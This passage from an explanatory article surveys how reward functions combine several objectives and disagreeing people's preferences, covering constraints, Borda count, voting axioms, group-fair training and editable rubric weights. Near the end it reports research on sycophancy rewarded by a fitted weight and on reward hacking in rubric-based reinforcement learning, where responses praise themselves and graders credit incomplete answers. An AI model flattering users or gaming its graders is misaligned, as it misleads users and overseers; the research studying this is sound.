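A floor on an average can break this condition, as the three routes show. A city that wants the fastest service with an average clearance of at least 0.3 prefers the middle route to the fast route, which fails the requirement. If each is mixed half and half with the wide route, the fast mixture averages (0.5, 0.5) and the middle mixture (0.2, 0.7). Both meet the requirement, so the city now prefers the fast mixture. Bowling's group gives a similar example and concludes that such goals fall outside what it means by rational preferences. Someone who finds the city's rule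 sensible will instead see the example as a limit of single rewards. Szepesvári takes this view in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), where he suggests that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

A floor on each trip is less of a challenge to the theory. It satisfies independence because each trip either passes or fails. It can break another condition, which lets the reward at each step depend only on the latest experience, because passing depends on the whole trip. The designer can fix this by giving the reward function the running totals of speed and clearance.

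### "Incomparable" as an answer

Another of the five conditions is completeness, which requires that a person either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana, from having no preference. Most preference data cannot record this difference. Methods that allow a third answer often treat it as a tie. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that researchers usually discard pairs that people call incomparable.

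When people are forced to choose, conflict between the options looks like noise in their answers. If the resident with the floor has to choose between the fast route and the wide one, she may pick either, because she finds both unacceptable. If she picks each once, the Bradley–Terry model treats her answers like those of someone who can't tell the routes apart. Drago's group cites experiments in which people put off decisions more often as the conflict between the options grew. In another experiment, people who could put off a choice chose more consistently than people who had to make one.

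Drago's group proposes an alternative with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The researchers require a model of these answers to assign the highest probability to a particular answer in three extreme cases. If one option is far better on every objective, that answer must be that it is better. If the options are the same on every objective, it must be "equal". If each is far better than the other on at least one objective, it must be "incomparable".

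Their own model gives each answer a score $h$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^h$. For two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's advantages in value. The scores are

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2), \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2),$$

$$h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2| + \beta.$$

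The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily a person says "equal" or "incomparable", and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. In the table, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and each unit of speed or clearance counts as five units of value.

| Pair | Bradley–Terry: first preferred | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option 0.6 higher on both scores | 99.8% | 88% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
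| Two identical routes | 50% | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| Fast route and wide route | 50% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 90% |

The Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction for the last two pairs, while the new model separates them.

The extra answer makes fitting harder. Drago's group proves that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the requirements has a loss that is convex in the differences in value for all four answers. This is because the loss for the answer "incomparable" has to be low at both ends of a range of pairs that runs from "much faster but much closer" through "identical" to "much slower but much farther away". If the range is endless, a convex loss that stays low at both ends has to be flat, so "incomparable" would be just as likely for identical options as for sharply conflicting ones. Some algebra on the other three losses then shows that "equal" can't be the most likely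 answer for identical options, which violates the requirements. The fit therefore lacks logistic regression's guarantee against local optima that aren't the best fit.

The proof covers cases in which the objectives themselves are unknown. If a designer already has two sub-rewards and requires non-negative weights, however, the sign of $\delta_1 - \delta_2$ is fixed for any pair whose scores conflict. Every $h$ is then a straight-line function of the weights, and the loss is convex. This no longer holds if people call a pair incomparable when one option is better on both scores, or if there are three or more sub-rewards.

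In the four-answer model, enough varied comparisons identify two objectives, up to a swap of their names and an unknown scale for the conflict between them. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, so collecting more answers does not always reveal what the objectives are. The work is mainly theoretical, with a small grid world as illustration, and does not show how real people would use the fourth answer. Some would probably choose it because a clip was too short or the question unclear, which Drago and colleagues recognise as a separate cause of the same answer. Even perfect data of this kind produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies, from which somebody still has to choose.

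### Floors as constraints

If people have a floor, the designer can write it into the training problem directly:

$$\text{maximise } J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_2(\pi) \ge b,$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the policy's average scores and $b$ is the floor. Safe RLHF, a well-known method for language models, works in this way. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and training raises helpfulness while it limits harm. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, develops another version, which maximises one objective and keeps the others above adjustable thresholds. It scaled to language models with billions of parameters and was robust to the choice of its settings.

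Many such methods use a weighted sum internally. They maximise

$$J_1(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_2(\pi) - b\bigr),$$

raise $\lambda$ while the policy is below the floor, and lower it while the policy is above. On the three routes, with a floor of 0.3 on average clearance, the robot takes the fast route whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Clearance is then zero, so $\lambda$ rises past 1, the robot switches to the wide route, and $\lambda$ falls again. The policy keeps swinging between the extremes and never takes the middle route. Agnihotri notes that methods of this type often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate.

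The floor also applies only to the average. A chatbot that scores 1 for harmlessness on 95 answers and 0 on the other five averages 0.95, which may satisfy the constraint even though five answers were harmful. To protect individual runs, the designer has to limit how often a run falls below the floor. If at most one trip in a hundred may score under 0.3 on speed or clearance, the robot has to take the middle route at least 99 per cent of the time.

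Constraints have an advantage over weights when the surroundings change. Suppose the city widens the pavement, and the wide route then scores 0.5 on speed instead of 0. The fastest way to average 0.3 on clearance is still to take the wide route on three trips in ten. But the speed weight at which the fast and wide routes tie rises from one half to two-thirds. With the old equal weights, the robot would now take the wide route every time and be slower than it needs to be.

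Constrained optimisation requires people to say which objective to maximise, which ones to constrain and where to set each threshold. Ordinary comparisons don't supply those thresholds, and one that nobody can test in advance may prove unattainable or far too lenient.

### Priority orders

Some people find it easier to rank considerations than to weight them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces HERON, which turns such a ranking into training data. HERON first compares two behaviours on the most important score. If the difference is larger than a set margin, that score decides which behaviour is preferred. Otherwise HERON moves to the next score, and it discards the pair if no score decides. It then trains a neural network on these automatic comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model, to learn a single reward.

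In simulated control tasks and traffic-light control, HERON matched or beat hand-weighted rewards, and in a coding task it produced more programs that passed their tests. It was also more robust to changes in the environment, since it doesn't depend on the scale of each score. But in the two simplest control tasks, the ranking came from the weights in the benchmark's own reward, which was also used to measure success. Those results show that a ranking can replace the weights in a weighted sum, but not that HERON captures a priority that a weighted sum would miss.

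The margins can also produce contradictory comparisons. Suppose clearance comes first and speed second, both with a margin of 0.1.

| Route | Clearance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.34 | 0.7 |

Q and P have clearances close enough to ignore, so Q beats P on speed. R beats Q for the same reason, but P beats R on clearance. No single reward can reproduce this cycle, so the network has to get at least one comparison wrong. People who use HERON therefore have to choose the margins as carefully as the ranking. Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to the standard deviation of the score in the collected data, so different data can change which consideration decides a comparison.

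### Weights supplied at run time

A designer can also train one policy that accepts the weights as an input. A hospital could give its delivery robot a high clearance weight during visiting hours and a lower one at night, without retraining it. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) trains such a policy from comparisons. During training, the system draws many lists of weights and asks a teacher which of two clips is better under each list. It learns a separate reward for each objective so that their weighted sum predicts the teacher's answers.

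On standard test tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward performed about as well as one trained on the true rewards, and it did better on energy management and simulated motorway driving. A learned reward can't describe the objectives better than the true rewards do, so the policy probably did better because the learned reward was easier to learn from.

With this method, a teacher answering under weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has to judge how much speed and clearance each clip contains and then combine them in those proportions. Drago and colleagues criticise this burden and point out that the stated weights supply the information that comparisons alone can't reveal. Mu, Luan and Jia also use one label for both ties and ambiguous judgements, so the data doesn't record conflict separately.

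Users of the finished policy have to specify the weights or fit them to comparisons. Changing the weights can change the constant rate at which the policy trades one reward for another, but the policy still maximises a weighted sum. No weights would make it choose the middle of the three routes.

### Keeping the profile until the choice

The remaining option is to delay combining the scores. A planner can keep the reward profile of every candidate route and apply a rule when it has to pick one. In the three-route example, it can discard any route that scores below 0.3 on either reward and take what is left. Similarly, a chatbot can write several answers, score each and return the most helpful one that is safe enough.

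For trained policies, Vamplew and colleagues recommend computing a set of good policies, selecting one that suits the current priorities and reviewing the outcome. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that has kept the objectives separate can detect that the right trade-off is unknown and, if there is time, shut down or ask a person.

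*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an economic argument for leaving preferences out of training and applying them when decisions are made. A lender, for instance, could train a model to predict the probability that a borrower repays and then decide how much worse a bad loan is than a missed good one, or it could build that judgement into training. Gans proves that the first approach is at least as good for any later decision if the second makes the model learn less detailed information. That condition can fail, even for a common way of weighting errors, and the main proof covers only predictions with two outcomes. Gans also argues that training a language model on one fixed weighting reduces flexibility when people's objectives are uncertain or varied.

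Training can reduce this flexibility, because a floor applied afterwards can select only from the routes the policy still suggests. In the delivery robot example, if the original policy takes each route a third of the time and suggests eight routes at random, the middle route is among them 96 per cent of the time. After training on equal weights with a penalty strength of 0.1, the figure is 74 per cent. Halving the penalty lets the policy move further from the original, and the figure drops to 41 per cent.

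If the choice is put off, somebody still has to make it later, often under time pressure, and needs a rule for doing so. Gans shows that building preferences into training can be better when people struggle to use detailed predictions or work out the right cut-off. A city planner with a week to compare routes may do well with a full list of profiles, but a nurse whose way is blocked by a robot would probably prefer that somebody had settled the trade-off beforehand.

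## One set of weights for people who disagree

A city that wants one set of weights for its delivery robots will probably question many residents and fit the weights to all their answers. If the residents want different things, the weights may suit none of them, and may even penalise something they all want.

### What pooling does

Suppose half the residents care only about speed and half only about clearance. They compare pairs of routes in which one route scores 0.3 higher on speed and 0.3 lower on clearance. Every resident has a clear preference, but each pair splits them evenly. Logistic regression therefore gives speed and clearance equal weights and predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer. One person who found the two routes equally good would produce the same data, so the fitted weights represent the residents as indifferent when they actually disagree.

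Suppose the two groups now compare three routes: a fast one with a reward profile of (1, 0), a wide one with (0, 1) and a balanced one with (0.7, 0.7). Each group ranks its own extreme first and the other group's last, so all three pairs split evenly, which only weights of zero predict. Those weights score every route the same, so a robot trained on them has no reason to take the balanced one. If the designer instead fits each group separately and averages the two sets of weights, she gets 0.5 and 0.5, and the balanced route scores 0.7 while the other two score 0.5.

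According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a policy trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, for rewards that can take any value on any option, that rule is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited answers, with every pair equally common.

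Suppose 60 per cent of residents weight speed at 0.9 and clearance at 0.1, and the other 40 per cent do the reverse. The city also adds a near-copy of the balanced route with slightly less clearance.

| Route | Speed | Clearance | Speed group's rank | Clearance group's rank | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Near-copy | 0.7 | 0.69 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
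| Wide | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 |

The balanced route gets 40 per cent against the fast one, 60 per cent against the wide one and 100 per cent against its near-copy, so its average count is 0.67 and it comes first. Without the near-copy, its count would be 0.5 and the fast route would win, so including a route that nobody would choose has changed the winner. The speed group could make the fast route win again by falsely claiming to prefer the near-copy to the balanced route, which would lower the balanced route's count to 0.47.

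The Borda count reflects where each person ranks an option but ignores how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a lot. In general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooling everyone's comparisons does rank options by average benefit if people's deviations from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every option.

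The same problem arises when judges use different criteria. Anthropic's public preference data contains one set of comparisons judged on helpfulness and another judged on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

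| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show their proposal, to learn a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution indicates that how good the response seems depends on something missing from the data, such as who judged it or by what standard. The cautious version scores each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution. This roughly halved the standard model's failures, but scoring by the average made them more common. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. Here, too, the designers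 knew which criterion each judge had used, so they could have fitted two sub-rewards and weighted them. The method is more useful when nobody has recorded the source of the disagreement.

### Unanimity and majorities

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the case where the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that each person also ranks options by a weighted sum, with personal weights, and they test rules for fitting the reward against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality, which here describes a rule rather than an option, requires the fitted reward to rank one option above another whenever everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted weights to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some list of weights can produce it.

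Nearly any fit that minimises a convex loss, including logistic regression and the hinge loss, can violate both requirements. In the four-route example, a weighted sum fitted to the pooled answers has a weight of about 0.33 on speed and −0.27 on clearance. Every resident wants more clearance, yet this reward ranks the near-copy above the balanced route. In every disputed pair, 60 per cent of residents choose the route with more speed and less clearance, so a negative clearance weight helps to predict those votes. The one unanimous comparison pushes the clearance weight upwards, but its two routes differ by only 0.01, so getting it wrong barely increases the loss.

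The general proof is similar and uses six options. Two groups rank three of them in opposite orders, and those disputes largely determine the weights. The other three are near-copies of the first three. One copy is placed so that everyone prefers it to its original, but the fitted weights don't give it a higher score. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) that one value in the published proof is wrong, but the result still holds after the correction.

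This mistake doesn't occur when the reward can give each option its own value. Anyone who prefers the near-copy to some other route also prefers the balanced route to that other route. The balanced route therefore does at least as well as the near-copy against every other route, and it beats the near-copy directly, so its Borda count is higher. A weighted sum can't adjust one route's reward alone, because changing a weight also changes the rewards of other routes. Unrestricted rewards still violate majority consistency, because most residents prefer the fast route to each of the others, but the balanced route has the highest Borda count.

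Ge and colleagues also tried fitting the weights only to the majority's choice on each pair. This satisfies majority consistency. However, they proved that any rule that uses only majority choices and must output a weighted sum violates Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 100 per cent, so when no weights can satisfy every majority, it may go against a unanimous one.

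Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, first counts how many other options each option beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the option with the highest count among those that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This ranks the four routes in the order fast, balanced, near-copy, wide. The rule satisfies both requirements, but a robot that follows this ranking always takes the fast route and gives 40 per cent of residents almost nothing they want.

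### Two attempts at a repair

Nasipuri and colleagues start from the same majority and unanimous preferences and look for weights that put the preferred response ahead by a small margin in every pair. Often no weights can do this, so each response also gets a slack, a number added to its reward. A linear program finds the weights that need the least slack in total. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous one. Unlike leximax Copeland, it returns an answer even when no weights respect every unanimous preference.

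Slack exists only for responses that people have already judged, so the designer has to score new ones by the weights alone. A second version therefore adds a penalty for every pair in which the score difference under the weights alone is smaller than the margin.

The team tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each run combined 500 questions and represented each statement with 768 features.

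| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack plus charge | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These percentages come from the weights alone, without slack, but they cover the same comparisons the team used for fitting. The method is designed to minimise such reversals, and with 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, it has a lot of room to overfit. A test on new questions would show whether the advantage lasts. The method also treats a three-to-two vote the same as a four-to-one vote.

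Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, keep the usual fitting method and change the data. They treat written principles as the voters, so violating an axiom could mean giving a higher reward to a less helpful and more toxic response. They explain that violations occur because disagreement limits how large the weights can grow, and comparisons with long difference vectors, or in common directions, have the most influence on the weights within that limit. They prove that violations can still occur with more flexible rewards, both polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters.

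Logistic regression on a weighted sum does satisfy Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody has compared, if the difference vectors all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. A designer can easily rescale the vectors, but covering every direction evenly may require new comparisons, and methods that select the most informative questions could make coverage less even. The result is purely theoretical, and majority consistency still fails. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure matters much, because with two groups, majority consistency requires the weights to jump from one group's to the other's as soon as the majority changes.

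### Which conflicts the features reveal

Even unrestricted rewards cannot match every pattern of disagreement. Suppose three people rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, which forms a cycle that no reward can reproduce.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the features determine how such a conflict appears. If responses 1 and 3 are identical on the only feature, they must get the same reward, and the misfit looks like missing information. Adding a second feature lets all three responses get different rewards and shows that the misfit comes from a cycle in the preferences. The fit doesn't improve, because the best reward predicts 50 per cent for every pair with or without the second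 feature.

Dong's group split prediction error into these two parts on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons. As they used more detailed features, the error from missing distinctions fell and the error from inconsistent majorities rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. That minimum probably reflects how they fitted the rewards, since an extra feature can always be given no influence and so can't make the best possible reward less accurate on the same comparisons. For the delivery robot, this means a short list of sub-rewards can hide a dispute, for example about noise.

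### Separate weights for groups

If the system can behave differently for different people, the designer can fit separate weights for each person or group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues did this for groups in a small controlled test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). Accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

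Group membership need not be known in advance. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each person to whichever of several rewards best predicts that person's answers, refits each reward to the people assigned to it, and repeats. This sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated the users, who came from two sharply different groups, and the researchers set the number of groups beforehand.

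Separate rewards don't settle what a single policy should do. Chakraborty's group trains it for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi),$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward of group $u$ under policy $\pi$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average and trains on that group's reward. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell gives the larger group first, where the groups differ in size.

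| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group first | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

When one group was ten times larger than the other, the single reward made the model worse for the minority than the original model. Protecting the worst-off group avoided this without visibly hurting the majority. However, balancing the data achieved much of the same gain, and with only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points are weak evidence.

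The approach also requires rewards that are comparable between groups, but the size of fitted rewards partly reflects how consistently people answer. Doubling one group's rewards could change which group counts as worst off. A very small group can also determine the outcome for everyone. According to *APPA* (2026), learning may also stall once the worst-off group improves. Its method instead gives every group some weight, with more for groups that training has served badly.

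### The case for one compromise

Personal weights can't resolve a conflict over an action that affects several people. A delivery robot's trip affects both the customer waiting for a parcel and the pedestrian on the pavement, so the robot needs one trade-off between them. A chatbot can adapt its tone to each user, but its decision whether to help with something dangerous also affects other people.

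The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports using a weighted sum of people's utilities here. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply it to people who each have their own weights on shared features. If person $n$ has weights $w_n$ and influence $a_n$, then

$$\sum_n a_n\,(w_n \cdot r) = \Bigl(\sum_n a_n w_n\Bigr) \cdot r,$$

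where $r$ is the reward profile. One list of weights can therefore represent the compromise exactly, provided that each person's preferences really are a weighted sum. The designer has to fit the individual lists first and average them afterwards, as in the example where the balanced route won. She also has to decide how to scale them. If every list adds up to one, nobody gets more influence by answering more consistently, but someone with a great deal at stake counts no more than someone with little.

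Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a system trained on pooled answers chooses between two options with the learned probabilities, its average effect is the same as picking a labeller at random for each question and following that person's choice. A group's influence then equals its share of the answers, and nobody gains by lying if labellers make no mistakes. A policy that always takes the highest-ranked option lacks this protection, which is why the speed group could gain by lying about the near-copy.

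A compromise can still harm some people, so the designer may set a floor under each person's welfare. Wojtowicz's group proves that this amounts to increasing $a_n$ for those who would otherwise fall below it. Protecting the worst-off person is the special case in which the floor is as high as possible. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, averaging, pooled training and random choice of a labeller all left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Floors prevented this, but raising them lowered average welfare. This trade-off was milder for kidney allocation and food donations, where people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength.

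Somebody still has to choose the influence weights and the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a governance question and don't address it. For the delivery robot, the city could publish each group's weights and the route each compromise would select, then let residents debate them. Discussion might also reveal a missing sub-reward, such as noise, but it is slow, and the people who turn up may not represent those who walk on the pavement. If residents still disagree, the city needs a rule for combining their weights, and it would do better to agree on that rule before anyone knows which route it would select.

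## Reading and correcting the learned weights

A designer can tell from the fitted weights what reward the system trains on, but only as far as the sub-reward scores are accurate. The designer needs experiments to find out whether people value things in those proportions and whether changing a weight will change the trained behaviour to match.

### Weights fitted to three models' rankings

Gaebler and colleagues ran such experiments with the 89 active items of their constitution-based rubric. Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) ranked the responses instead of people, and each model supplied the data for its own reward. For each prompt, the team prepared two to nine candidate responses, and the model scored them all on every item. The model then read the full constitution and ranked the responses by repeatedly picking, from those remaining, the one that best fitted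 the constitution.

The team fitted the weights to about 800 rankings per model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists:

$$P(y_1 \text{ first}, y_2 \text{ second}, \dots) = \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{R(y_j)}}{e^{R(y_j)} + \dots + e^{R(y_n)}}.$$

Each factor is the chance of picking that response from those still left. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 per cent.

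These weights summarise how a language model applies one company's written principles, so they are at best indirect evidence of what people value. The team compared the fitted rewards with five neural reward models. On requests where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other topics. The team cautions that closer agreement isn't always better, since reward models trained on preference data can reward flattery.

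### Changing selected weights

To test whether editing the weights could control the model's behavior, the team changed a few weights and kept the rest. They used the new reward to pick the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt in a separate set, then fine-tuned the original model to imitate those picks. The prompts, candidates and training settings stayed the same throughout.

For political lean, the modified reward was

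$$R' = R_0 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}}),$$

where $R_0$ is the fitted reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the candidates, and the two $g$ scores measure how fully a response argues each side. With $\beta = 1$, a response gains one standard deviation of reward if it scores one level higher on conservative argument and one level lower on liberal argument. The team tried values from −3 to 3, and also gave the political items strict priority over everything else.

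As $\beta$ rose, all three models gave more conservative answers, including on seven topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range of a collection of existing models. Another language model measured political lean by predicting whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more, so these results depend on how well it predicts their reactions.

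In a second experiment, the team raised the weights on four helpfulness items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult, and left the weights on harm unchanged. The trained models became more helpful but also more harmful. The design made this likely, because the team had selected requests for which the more helpful of two existing responses was also the less safe, and its helpfulness measure gave the top score to usable help with a harmful request. The experiment shows that changing a weight can move a model along a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but not how much less safe a more helpful model would be on ordinary requests.

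The team also changed both sets of weights together. Political lean had little effect on harmfulness, but more weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when its political weights were strongly conservative. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following varied little with the weights, although some fine-tuned models scored below the original models.

### A positive weight on sycophancy

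In the same study, reading the weights exposed a fault. The models rated poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after a user said they liked or disliked the work. The difference between the average ratings in the two cases measures sycophancy. Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative.

A positive weight on sycophancy means that the reward favours the more sycophantic of two responses that score the same on the other 88 items. It doesn't prove that Gemma favours flattery, because overlapping items can raise or lower one another's weights. The team could correct the reward without knowing the cause. It penalised both sycophancy and "performative independence" (shifting away from the user's opinion), because penalising sycophancy alone might have encouraged contrariness.

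The gap between the ratings shrank substantially in all three models, and also for written arguments, which had not appeared in training. With the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in any existing model the team tested. Part of the remaining gap comes from grading errors. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy score, a larger penalty makes the wrong choice more likely. The team suggests averaging several gradings to reduce these errors.

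To prevent similar faults elsewhere, the team refitted the weights so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The two political items could take either sign. Steering worked much as before. For Gemma, this rule removes the reward for sycophancy but doesn't necessarily add a penalty, so a designer who wants a penalty still has to choose its size.

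The sycophancy weight was easy to catch because it had the wrong sign, but a weight with the right sign that is three times too large looks no different from a correct one. People may also overlook large errors in a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but showed different amounts of their workings. Participants could anticipate the predictions of a clear model with few inputs more accurately, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiments used predictions rather than rewards, but someone checking 89 weights also has a lot of information to take in.

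### Bias in the preference labels

A rubric can also limit which biases the reward can learn. In another experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, a model recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person with a male or female name. The team reversed each preference that went against the gender stereotype with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1. The share of preferences that matched the stereotype was between 52 and 58 per cent at a probability of 0 and rose to 100 per cent at a probability of 1.

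Language models trained with neural reward models picked up much of this bias and carried it over to film recommendations. Those trained with rubric rewards changed little, whether or not the signs of the weights were fixed. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender but doesn't record which gender benefits, so the item's weight can discourage unequal treatment but cannot directly favour stereotypes.

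Some of the rubric's stability in this comparison may come from extra data. The team fitted the rubric weights to the biased preferences together with the unaltered rankings from its other experiments, but fine-tuned the neural models on the biased preferences alone.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the result. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points and lowered women's by the same amount. If a model predicts these scores as well as its inputs allow, the gap between male and female versions of the same application is

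$$\text{gap} = \text{gap without added bias} + 2b\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much switching the apparent gender changes the probability, judged from the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. For standard text embeddings, which turn a document into a list of numbers, $\Delta$ was 0.91. An advantage of one point therefore added about 1.8 points to the gap, on a scale from 4 to 20. Inputs that reveal less about gender pass on less of the bias.

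The same formula shows a risk for rubrics. Even without added bias, the embedding model scored male versions 0.64 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.56. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that was more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute for it. A rubric that omits a relevant item could cause the same problem.

When the labels are biased, a reward that fits them less well can be better to train on. But a rubric that can't represent a bias may also be unable to represent a legitimate preference, and we can't tell from the fit alone which of the two made it worse.

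### Under reinforcement learning

In these experiments, the reward was used only to choose among a few ready-made responses, four for a typical harmful request. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses and training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy is much more likely to exploit errors in the grading. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes one example, in which responses praise themselves with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant" and the grader scores them as if the praise were true. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method with reinforcement learning.

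Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested rubric rewards this way, though the weights came with the rubrics rather than being fitted to preferences. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they measured the share, by weight, of newly credited rubric items that three stronger models all rejected.

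| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of an item, when it merely implied the required point, or when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

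A better grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Some readers might accept longer answers for the sake of completeness, but few would want more errors in medical advice.

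Here no single weight would have looked wrong, but adding up the weights by type before training would have revealed an imbalance. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the items by type and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The study doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, since nobody retrained the model with different weights, and each setting had only one training run.

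### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

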